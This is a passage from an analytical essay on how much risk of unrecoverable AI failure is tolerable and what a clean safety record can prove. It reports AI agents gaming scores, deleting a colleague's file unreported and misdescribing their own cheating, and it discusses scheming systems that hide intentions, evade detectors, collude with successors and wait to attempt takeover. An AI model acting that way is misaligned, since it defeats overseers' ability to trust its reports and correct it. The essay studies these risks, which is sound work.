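The claim about infinite loss is much weaker. Every course of action carries some chance of ruin, including doing without AI, since AI might have prevented a war or a pandemic. If all options are infinitely bad, a one in a billion chance of extinction counts the same as a one in two chance. The loss also may not be infinite. If natural disasters alone would end humanity after 870,000 years on average, the future at stake is vast but finite.

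People also accept tiny risks of ruin all the time. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith imagines buying a bottle of water and taking a sip. If the water contained a deadly poison, he would never learn from his mistake. But this is so unlikely that he has no reason to worry.

Taleb and colleagues could reply that a sip of water endangers only one person, who is free to take that risk. Carlsmith has another example that avoids this reply, in which scientists plan a small experiment of a new kind near a supervolcano. The experiment could conceivably set off an eruption that kills everyone, but all the evidence suggests that this is extremely unlikely. A rule that allowed no risk of extinction would forbid the experiment and much else.

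Taleb and colleagues allow that some risks are practically zero, because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. They therefore concede that the size of the probability matters, so the dispute is about which risks are small enough to ignore. Those who disagree with them about genetically modified crops mostly disagree about that. Carlsmith thinks the chance of failure with superhuman AI, unlike with a bottle of water, might be reasonably high, in which case the lack of a second chance would matter a great deal.

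### Aircraft and reactors

Safety regulators have had to decide how much risk of catastrophic failure to tolerate. In Europe and the United States, designers of large airliners must show that any system failure that would cause a crash is "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The number comes from a rough calculation. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these. To do no worse, new designs could have at most one accident from system faults per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred potential failures of this kind, and divided the allowed rate by a hundred.

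The standards for nuclear reactors look looser, although they cover a whole year of operation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of a one in 10,000 chance per reactor per year of serious damage to the core, and a one in 100,000 chance of a large early release of radioactive material. If all the world's 400 or so reactors only just met the benchmark for core damage, one of them would suffer serious core damage about every 25 years.

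Both standards allow some disasters, and the public has broadly tolerated them because the harm is contained. A plane crash kills at most a few hundred people, and investigators can then study the wreckage. The 1986 Chernobyl accident made a region uninhabitable, but engineers elsewhere were able to improve their reactors.

Neither standard would be strict enough for a widely used machine that could cause an unrecoverable failure. Suppose there were a million AI systems, each with an independent one in a billion chance per hour of causing such a failure. On average, the first would occur after a thousand hours, or about six weeks. Keeping expected deaths the same as for an airliner would require a probability about forty million times smaller, because humanity has about forty million times as many people as an airliner carries. It would also be unclear how anyone could verify a probability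 that small.

But this kind of calculation leaves out the benefits. Passengers accept some risk because they want to get somewhere, and superhuman AI might bring much larger benefits than a flight.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. He imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but has a fixed chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Society has to decide how long to run it.

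The answer depends on what people would give up for an extra year of life. Jones estimates that Americans value a year at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes annually. Call this ratio v, the growth rate g and the yearly risk of extinction δ. Society should run the AI as long as

δ × v ≤ g.

The left side is the expected loss of life from another year of AI, and the right side is the gain in consumption. If δ is 2 percent, the loss is 0.12 and the gain is 0.10, so society should never switch the AI on. If δ is 1 percent, the loss is 0.06 and the AI is worth using. But as people get richer, they have more to lose, so v rises, and they should stop using the AI when v reaches 10.

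How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Consumption must then grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes forty years and carries a total extinction risk of 33 percent. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit. Consumption then needs to grow by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a risk of 4 percent. When γ is 3, the risk is 2 percent.

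Jones says the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up". To avoid having to guess the danger, he also asks what one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking for a permanent improvement. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in three cases: consumption growing by 10 percent a year, immediate unlimited consumption, and 10 percent growth combined with a halving of the death rate, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

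| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because rich people don't gain much from becoming richer. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. As Jones points out, a lower death rate and a lower extinction risk both reduce the chance of dying, so someone facing a 1 percent chance of death each year might reasonably trade one for the other.

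The model compares using the AI now with never using it, and assumes that without AI the death rate would never improve. If people could have the same medical advances twenty years later at a tenth of the risk, the case for accepting a 29 percent risk would be much weaker. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research reduces the danger.

### The deaths that delay would cost

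Nick Bostrom's earlier work helped make extinction from AI a serious subject, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) focuses on the deaths that AI might prevent. Bostrom objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, and instead compares it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die in surgery, but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

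In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, they die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it with a probability x of failure raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also cover a much smaller benefit, in which people gain only 20 years. The limit is then 33 percent.

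Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a risk of 97 percent, since waiting might make the technology safer. If the initial risk is 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait in his model is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50 percent, it is about nine years. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to test, which is when a pause has the most option value. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a while before full deployment.

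The 97 percent figure also depends heavily on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If people value each year of life 3 percent less than the one before, as in one of Bostrom's later models, the highest acceptable risk for a now-or-never launch falls to about 44 percent. If safety makes no progress, a 50 percent risk is then never worth taking, though it would be worth taking immediately if all years were valued equally.

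Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, because it leaves out important considerations, including future generations.

### The value judgements behind the numbers

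Leaving out future generations makes delaying superintelligence much harder to justify. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of those now alive. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths. If only existing people count, a year's delay must lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save lives overall. If a hundred times as many people would live in the future as are alive today, and their lives count equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.0075 points. On these assumptions, people should be willing to wait much longer for small improvements in safety.

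Some risk can be tolerable even when future people are counted. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the risk of launching artificial general intelligence against other dangers that could end humanity during a delay. Delay is worthwhile in such a model only if it improves safety by more than these dangers reduce the chance of survival. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

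Jones found that unless AI lowers the death rate, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as society gives more weight to the future. But if AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can push the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because future people would live longer too. This result again relies on the assumption that nobody could ever get the longer lives in any other way.

Another judgement is whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Bostrom's simple model likewise lets one replace the probability of extinction with the expected share of people killed. Many people would disagree because, unlike extinction, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors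 who could rebuild. Jones accepts that this view could justify more caution.

Neither model gives any weight to human control for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that, on his assumptions, the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100 percent, because such a system might not kill everybody. Under his simplest model, a superintelligence that kept people healthy for 1,400 years but never let them make another important decision would be a success. Anyone who thinks people should be able to correct their mistakes and choose their own future would consider that outcome a disaster and tolerate much less risk than his figures suggest.

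People also differ in how much risk they would accept. Jones's model implies that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, and Bostrom expects the old and the sick to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. An average across all these people doesn't establish that they consent. People who think flying is too dangerous can choose not to fly, but nobody could opt out of an unrecoverable failure of superhuman AI.

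## What a good record can and cannot show

Once people agree on an acceptable risk of unrecoverable failure, somebody has to show that a particular AI system stays below it. A long record of good behaviour is the obvious evidence, but it may not be enough. According to the fourth premise of the argument about human delegation, a record of recoverable failures doesn't show that an unrecoverable one is improbable. Engineers who write software for aircraft faced a version of this problem decades ago.

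### How long a clean record must be

Suppose a system has completed n trials without a failure, and each trial independently carries the same unknown probability p of failure. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean record would be a surprising stroke of luck. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time, so the largest value left satisfies

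(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a surgeon who has performed 300 operations without losing a patient could still have a death rate of 1 percent. Washington and Moscow have both had nuclear weapons since 1949, and 77 years without a nuclear war between them can't rule out a risk of up to 3.9 percent a year. Barrett and colleagues' average estimate of 2 percent a year is consistent with that history, since it would give the two countries about a one in five chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

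Engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to show by testing alone that a system meets the airliner standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. One system running day and night would take about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours.

Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability that safety-critical software needs. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a program with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

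Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, expressed the problem as a forecast. If an observer starts with no other information, and a program has run for T hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

T / (T + t).

After 1,000 perfect hours, there is therefore only an even chance of another 1,000, and one chance in ten of another 9,000.

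Finding and repairing faults doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. Engineers find and fix the faults that show up often first, so the ones that remain rarely show up. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, so engineers can't simply add the running hours before the repair to the hours after it.

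### What else can count as evidence

Some complex products have proved extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime per year until a large outage in January 1990. It is hard to know in advance which products will be this reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds of evidence besides testing.

A developer might point to earlier successes with the same method. If all n earlier projects succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next one still has a one in twelve chance of failing. The calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, but nobody had a good measure of how similar two pieces of software were.

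Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification. Computers now check such proofs, so errors in them are much less of a worry than they were in 1993. But a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters in the real world.

Engineers can also improve a trusted design in small steps and leave each version in service long enough to build a record. This works best when the parts interact in simple ways. Strengthening one part of a machine can shift the strain to another part not built to bear it, and in some large programs the repairs eventually do as much harm as good.

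Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining these kinds of evidence would raise confidence somewhat, but nowhere near enough to justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The profession has largely accepted this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that a later international safety standard, IEC 61508, recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

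Their most practical suggestion was to design systems that don't need such reliable software. Under British guidelines for nuclear power stations, designers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. If they needed more safety, they had to add separate mechanisms. The equivalent for AI would be to limit what a system can do, so that a modest record is enough.

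AI companies have one advantage over aircraft makers, which is that a million copies of a model could accumulate three billion operating hours in about four months. But companies often replace a model after a few months, and the old model's failure-free hours are only indirect evidence about the new one. All the copies might also react badly to an event that hasn't happened yet, and running a million copies would provide little more evidence about that than running one.

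More importantly, as with the shop owner's thirty bookkeepers, an hour counts as a trial only if the system could have failed in the relevant way during that hour. A million copies answering emails therefore provide excellent evidence only about how the system answers emails.

### One loss that outweighs the rest

A large sample can also mislead if very rare cases cause most of the harm. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 failures cost a company £10,000 each, and the other one costs £100 million. The true average is about £110,000 per failure. After 300 failures, there is a 74 percent chance that the company has not yet had a £100 million one. In that case, its average loss so far is £10,000, about one eleventh of the true average.

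The company's accountants would also have no warning that the figure was wrong. Every loss so far has been identical, so the usual formula for the margin of error gives zero. If the next failure is the expensive one, the average jumps to about £342,000, which is three times too high.

The rule of three gives a better estimate. After 300 failures without an expensive one, the chance that any given failure is expensive could still be as high as 1 percent, so the average loss could be as high as about £1 million. Even this estimate relies on knowing that no failure can cost more than £100 million, which the company couldn't have learned from its own losses because they were all £10,000.

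Employee fraud is also heavy-tailed, but large frauds are common enough to appear in a survey of 2,402 cases. A company can study them, buy insurance and set money aside. With an unrecoverable failure, the average outcome looks good until the failure happens, and afterwards nobody can use the corrected average.

### Agents who shape their own record

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, managed money for charities, banks and thousands of private clients. For many years he reported gains of around 1 percent a month, with losses in fewer than one month in ten. Investors valued this steadiness more than the size of the gains. But he was not making the trades shown on his clients' statements, and he used deposits from some clients to pay withdrawals by others. In late 2008, clients asked to withdraw more than he had. Their statements showed a total of about $65 billion,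 most of which had never existed.

An investor who applied the rule of three to Madoff's record would have become more confident every month. The calculation would have been correct, but Madoff made up the smooth returns, so a longer record was evidence only that he could keep producing convincing account statements.

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, worked this out years earlier by asking how Madoff could have earned the returns. The strategy Madoff described needed more stock index options than existed on the exchange. Markopolos first took his suspicions to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000. Its staff examined Madoff's business more than once but never confirmed the trades with an outside party.

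An AI system that wanted power would have a similar reason to behave well while people were watching. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of loyalty the more likely a disloyal system is to behave the same way. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that a new system is a schemer, meaning that it only pretends to be loyal until it can seize power. Suppose also that a loyal system always passes the developer's tests.

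Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system is a schemer, and that a system that isn't one passes every test. If a schemer also passes every test, the chance that the system is a schemer is still 10 percent after a million tests. If a schemer gives itself away in one test out of a thousand, it has only a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 in a row, so a clean record of that length would lower the probability of a schemer to about 0.5 percent. Good behaviour is therefore strong evidence that a system is not a clumsy schemer, but it does very little to rule out a careful one, and more capable systems can be more careful.

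### Generalising without room for mistakes

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith treats this as part of a wider problem he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system only in situations where its failure would be survivable, but they then have to rely on it in situations where it really could take over. They can't test its behaviour there directly, because the test would itself create the danger, and if the system failed, they could not correct the mistake and try again.

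A record of good behaviour where takeover is impossible is at most indirect evidence about behaviour where takeover is possible, and only if something links the two situations. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. Engineers also landed people on the moon at the first attempt. And a developer needs a system to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one.

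But the link is harder to establish for advanced AI. People may not be able to tell whether a complicated piece of work is honest, so they may reward cheating by mistake during training. They may also know too little about how the system reaches its decisions. And as systems become more capable, fewer situations are safe to test. If a system could manipulate almost anyone it talked to, even a conversation with a tester would be risky.

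Developers could respond by tricking the system into thinking it has a chance to take over when it doesn't. If this always worked, it would remove much of the problem. Carlsmith doubts that people can count on fooling a smarter system, although tools that alter what the system believes might help. He also warns that if developers keep training a system until their detector no longer finds scheming, they may only teach it to hide scheming better. It is safer to keep the detector out of training and use it to check the result.

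More hopefully, Carlsmith points out that AI researchers can quickly and cheaply test a model in a million slightly different situations, with help from other AI systems, which psychologists can't do with a person. He thinks people may soon have better grounds for trusting an AI system of roughly human ability to refuse a chance at world power than for trusting a human to do so. That would be an impressive achievement, but few people would want to give any human a chance at world power.

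### A past without extinction

The worst failures may be missing from the record because nobody would survive to record them. Investors call a mild version of this problem survivorship bias. For example, someone who judged the safety of banking from the histories of today's banks would leave out Barings, which collapsed in 1995.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that a similar bias affects estimates of natural risks to humanity. Observers who look back at their past will find no extinction of their own species, however dangerous their world is. They will also tend to find too few of the disasters that their ancestors were lucky to survive.

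Suppose a thousand planets each have a 50 percent chance of a disaster that kills everyone nine times out of ten. About 500 planets escape the disaster, and another 50 have it but keep some survivors. Of these 550 inhabited planets, only 50, or 9 percent, have a disaster in their past. Inhabitants who took 9 percent as the risk would be estimating less than a fifth of the true figure. Their estimate is too low because it leaves out the planets where everyone died, a bias that Ćirković and colleagues call an anthropic shadow.

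The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). People on one planet are trying to infer the risk they faced from their own history, not choosing a sample from the surviving planets, and their evidence includes the fact that they are still there.

Taking survival for granted can greatly weaken the evidence from a quiet past. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet with no past disaster are unsure whether the chance of one was 50 percent or 1 percent. A quiet past had a probability of 0.5 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, so it favours the lower risk by about two to one. An analyst worried about the anthropic shadow would consider only planets with survivors. Among these, the probability of a quiet past is 0.91 in the first case and 0.999 in the second, so the evidence favours the lower risk by only 1.1 to one.

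But survival was more likely if the risk was low. Its probability was 0.55 in the first case and 0.991 in the second, which favours the lower risk by 1.8 to one. Multiplying 1.8 by 1.1 gives the original ratio of about two to one, so the worried analyst, who leaves out the factor of 1.8, has discarded most of the evidence.

Survival can be informative even though nobody could have observed their own extinction. In a well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie, fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has excellent reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

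Thomas's argument is persuasive for people reasoning about their own planet. It is more controversial if the universe contains a vast number of inhabited planets, since some would have survivors whatever the risk, and philosophers disagree about what a survivor should then conclude. In either case, the argument only restores the ordinary value of a past without catastrophe as evidence. Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war are still only seventy-seven years of evidence, and that evidence concerns people with nuclear weapons rather than superhuman AI.

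### How often today's agents cheat

AI agents already have a control record of their own. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. The averages ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

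Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

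These rates are useful to a company choosing an agent, because a difference between 1 percent and 60 percent is far too large to be chance. Smaller differences are weaker evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a different test, but a perfect score doesn't prove that a model never cheats. By the rule of three, a model that never cheated in 300 runs could still have a true cheating rate of 1 percent.

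Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts on an early version of one programming test. A customer whose tasks resemble that test would learn little from a low average rate on other tasks.

Gray Swan's test measures something close to P(F) in the earlier formula, the chance that an agent misuses its freedom, for small failures in artificial settings. Employee fraud statistics are similar, but fraud examiners mostly see the thieves, while Gray Swan also counts the honest runs. The cheating rate ignores the size of the harm, so faking a score counts the same as destroying a colleague's work. The test also does not measure P(U | F), because none of these failures could have been unrecoverable.

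Investigators miss some cases of AI cheating, as they do with fraud. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its cyber skills tests, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have overlooked some cases. All five models in those tests cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that when AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time. Those answers are much cruder than Madoff's forged statements, but they are a reason not to let agents write their own records.

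Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. Nearly 80 percent involved either no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4 percent involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model classified them, so the percentages are rough. Even if the reports were a perfect random sample of failures, finding no permanent loss of human control among them would only show that fewer than about one failure in 1,200 has that result. That limit would apply only to agents like these, most of which had no means of taking control.

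Catastrophic risk could therefore rise even if cheating rates stayed the same or fell. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more harmful. A company that halved its model's cheating rate but gave it ten times as much authority would not necessarily have made the model safer.

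Still, small-scale cheating may reveal something about a model's character. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view in the title, which has some experimental support. Faisal describes research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Carlsmith cautions that we don't yet know which flaws in training lead to which dangers, and a model that cheats on its tasks won't necessarily try to kill everyone.

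A high rate of cheating is therefore stronger evidence against a model than a low rate is in its favor. A model that cheats often is plainly not doing what its users want, but one that hardly ever cheats may be loyal or may have learned when cheating is a bad idea.

### Joining the record to its causes

Someone defending the human record could reply that this standard of proof is absurd. Engineers don't need to watch a bridge for 340,000 years to trust it, because they know how steel behaves under load. If the bridge holds a hundred tonnes in a test, they can be confident that it will hold fifty. Scientists routinely draw conclusions far beyond a modest record, provided they understand what produced it.

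This reply is correct, and it limits the fourth premise, because people can learn something about unrecoverable failures from a record of recoverable ones if they also understand the causes. Before Apollo 11 landed on the moon, for example, astronauts had flown the lander in Earth orbit and then to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface. Engineers understood gravity and rocket engines well enough to know which parts of the landing were still untested.

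Software is harder to reason about than steel because a tiny change in input can completely change its output. That is why Littlewood and Strigini thought engineers could not make software safe just by testing it under greater stress, as they do with machinery. Engineers planning a moon landing also faced no deliberate deception about what would happen when the lander arrived.

For AI, people would first need to know why a system behaves well. A system that refuses to steal because it expects to get caught will behave differently when it can't be caught. Researchers can test for this by changing the apparent chance of detection while keeping everything else the same. But a capable scheming system could recognise the experiment, so researchers would also need a way to examine its reasoning without relying on its cooperation.

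They would then need to know which changes of circumstance could alter the behaviour. Carlsmith gives a deliberately silly example. An AI system must never press a certain button, even though pressing it would make many tasks easier. Its developers have never tested it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They could train it with other people, then test whether it still avoids the button when it first meets fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills. If it does, and it isn't trying to deceive them, they have good reason to expect it to avoid the button with Dolphins fans too.

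The inference works because one team's fans are much like another's, but a real opportunity to take over the world may be unlike anything developers could safely use for practice. Power might change a system's priorities, as it sometimes does with people, or expose a weakness that smaller temptations had not. Developers would need a theory of how training shapes a system's aims that can predict its behaviour in new kinds of situation, and a series of successful predictions to support it.

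Carlsmith recommends not increasing a system's abilities at the same time as giving it dangerous options, because a change in ability could alter its motives in ways that are harder to foresee. He also sees no need to leap straight to a vastly superhuman system. Each generation only has to be safe enough to help people with the next, and success with one generation is some evidence that the method works. The computer scientist Boaz Barak and Yudkowsky disagree about whether smaller failures would give people a warning along the way. Carlsmith is very worried that efforts to rule out scheming will fall short, and thinks the final step may require new ideas as well as more experiments.

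People understand fairly well why human failures have mostly been survivable. This understanding gives them good reason to expect the record to continue for AI systems that they keep under the same conditions, but not for a system that could escape those conditions.

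## Whether smaller failures would come first

In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke apart over the Mediterranean within three months of each other, killing all 56 people on board. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal failed from fatigue. Manufacturers then changed how they built aircraft. If AI systems also failed on a small scale first, people could find out why before any system was able to escape their control.

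Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who runs the research institute MIRI, think developers could learn from such failures and still not know enough. Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, expects the failures to come early and grow, and he expects people to learn a great deal from them.

### Before and after

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods. In the first, no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, some AI or group of AIs would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* define the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. Developers have to work out how to do this during the first period, using methods that will keep working in the second. Carlsmith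 calls this problem generalisation without room for mistakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a colleague dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power, but that wouldn't show you what he would do with an army that could intimidate parliament. As mock dictator he has no army, and the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up and refuse him the job.

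Yudkowsky and Soares accept that reading an AI's internal states, or tricking it into thinking it could take over, might help. But developers would then rely on a theory of how the AI thinks, and they couldn't fully test that theory until the AI had a real chance to betray them. The theory would also have to cover how the AI's thinking changes as it becomes more intelligent or builds a successor.

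The argument does not require a sudden jump in AI ability. When Barak objected that AI improves gradually, Yudkowsky replied that developers would still have to generalise from failures they can observe to one that would kill them. Gradual change can still lead to an all-or-nothing outcome. Lake ice thins a little every day in spring, but someone walking across it either reaches the other side or falls in.

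The book adds a reason why companies might not stop in time. It compares them to people climbing a ladder in the dark, where every rung but the top one earns them five times as much money as the last. If anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

### Many chances, all missed

Barak (2025), in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, calls this picture too "binary". AI systems acquire different skills at different times, so he expects no single moment when they become superhuman. Meanwhile, people will be using AI to defend themselves and to study how to control it. If today's methods start to fail as models grow, researchers should be able to see this and learn which ones still work.

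Barak also changes the story of the mock dictator. In his version, the colleague has many generations. The first does small programming jobs, and later ones do the work of an intern, then a manager, and then perhaps a real mayor and a provincial governor. For the book's scenario to come true, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds this very unlikely, though he doesn't call it impossible. If developers fail to remove a tendency to pursue hidden goals, he expects it to cause growing harm in the real world well before any AI could kill everyone.

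Barak thinks things could still go badly because people may explain the failures away, in which case humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all". People have also discounted warning signs from human agents. Kerviel's colleagues asked questions while his hidden positions grew, but nobody stopped him in time. Lieutenant Colonel Tejero, who stormed the Spanish parliament in 1981, had plotted a coup in 1978, for which a military court sentenced him to seven months and let him keep his rank.

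Both cases support Barak's expectation that a bad agent shows itself early. They also suggest that early warnings are much less useful than he hopes unless somebody is willing to act on them. One commenter on his essay complained that AI failures are already growing and that companies patch each one without fixing the underlying problem.

### Smooth progress and sudden failure

Another commenter accepted that AI would improve gradually but denied that its failures would gradually grow in size. The commenter argued that, with current methods, the probability of a catastrophic failure changes smoothly instead.

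In a hypothetical example, five successive generations of AI have chances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 percent of taking over the world. Each is only somewhat more dangerous than the last, and there is a 72 percent chance that none of them takes over. But if one does, people may have seen only petty cheating beforehand, and no AI takeover of even a town or a small country.

Barak replied that he wasn't sure he understood the point, and repeated that he expected the harm to grow exponentially. Whether smaller failures would come first probably depends on why the systems fail. An agent that is careless, or that wants many small things it shouldn't have, will cause failures of every size. But an agent with one large aim may have no reason to cause a small failure, which would only get it caught. Mir Jafar, for example, had no reason to betray the nawab in small ways when he could wait for a battle.

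A third commenter turned this into a simple model. An AI estimates its own chance of taking over, and the estimate rises by one percentage point a day as the AI gains ability or resources. It will act only when the estimate reaches 23 percent, so it behaves perfectly for 22 days and makes a full attempt to take over on the 23rd.

The AI's developers might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points. It would then act on day 18, when its true chance was 18 percent, and they would probably stop it and learn something. But the same trick would be almost useless against an AI that waited until it estimated its chances at 99 percent, because its true chance would then be 94 percent. The developers also wouldn't know the AI's threshold, and they might have no reliable way to measure its estimate or make their own.

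Barak objected that the model treats AI as a single entity that cares only about taking over. He argued that there will be many copies of each system, and that several companies will have systems of similar ability. Even if every copy judged its chances correctly, some would get caught. If a thousand copies each had an independent 1 percent chance of moving too early, at least one almost certainly would. This is a good reply if the copies act independently, but if they all reason alike, they may all decide to wait.

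Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked what would happen if scheming AIs were allies, each content to let a later model take over instead. He described a pessimistic case in which AIs above some level of ability can reliably hide their scheming, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the schemers that were bad at hiding, and would have to apply what they learned to much more capable ones. The most informative schemers would be those almost able to hide reliably, but researchers would often miss them.

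Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but he expected useful findings from current and upcoming models, even if they showed the problem getting worse. He doubted that an early model would identify with its successors strongly enough to hide its intentions and wait for them. Human schemers seldom identify with their successors that strongly. Kerviel, for example, stood to gain from that year's bonus, not from a future trader's success. This impatience is one reason human failures come to light while they are still survivable, but nobody yet knows whether AI systems would be similarly impatient.

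One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming disagreed with him about what failure would look like. The co-author expected that as models became better at recognising tests, and companies trained them against the misconduct they found, the rate of observed misconduct would fall to zero, which would look like progress.

This objection is the most damaging for Barak because it does not assume that different generations of AI conspire with each other. Companies have a commercial reason to remove visible misconduct, and they could do so without knowing its cause.

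### Rehearsals for a first attempt

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* offers a way to narrow the dispute with the idea of a first critical try, the first time an AI could take over and human survival depends on it choosing not to. People might not know when this was happening, and surviving it once would not end the danger, because an even more powerful AI could follow. Carlsmith thinks people should work to keep any single AI from ever getting into that position.

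Even if there is a first critical try, people can learn a great deal beforehand from experiments, and they might catch AIs in failed attempts to take over. The Moon landing showed that practice in similar settings with less at stake can be enough to succeed at the first attempt. So a pessimist has to show both that nobody would learn anything from a catastrophe and that no sufficiently similar, less dangerous setting exists for AI.

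The Apollo programme had smaller failures first. In January 1967 a fire during a test on the launch pad killed three astronauts. NASA redesigned the hatch and removed much of the flammable material from the cabin, and two and a half years later it landed two men on the Moon. NASA could apply what it learned from the fire to spaceflight because a cabin burns for the same reasons on the ground as in space.

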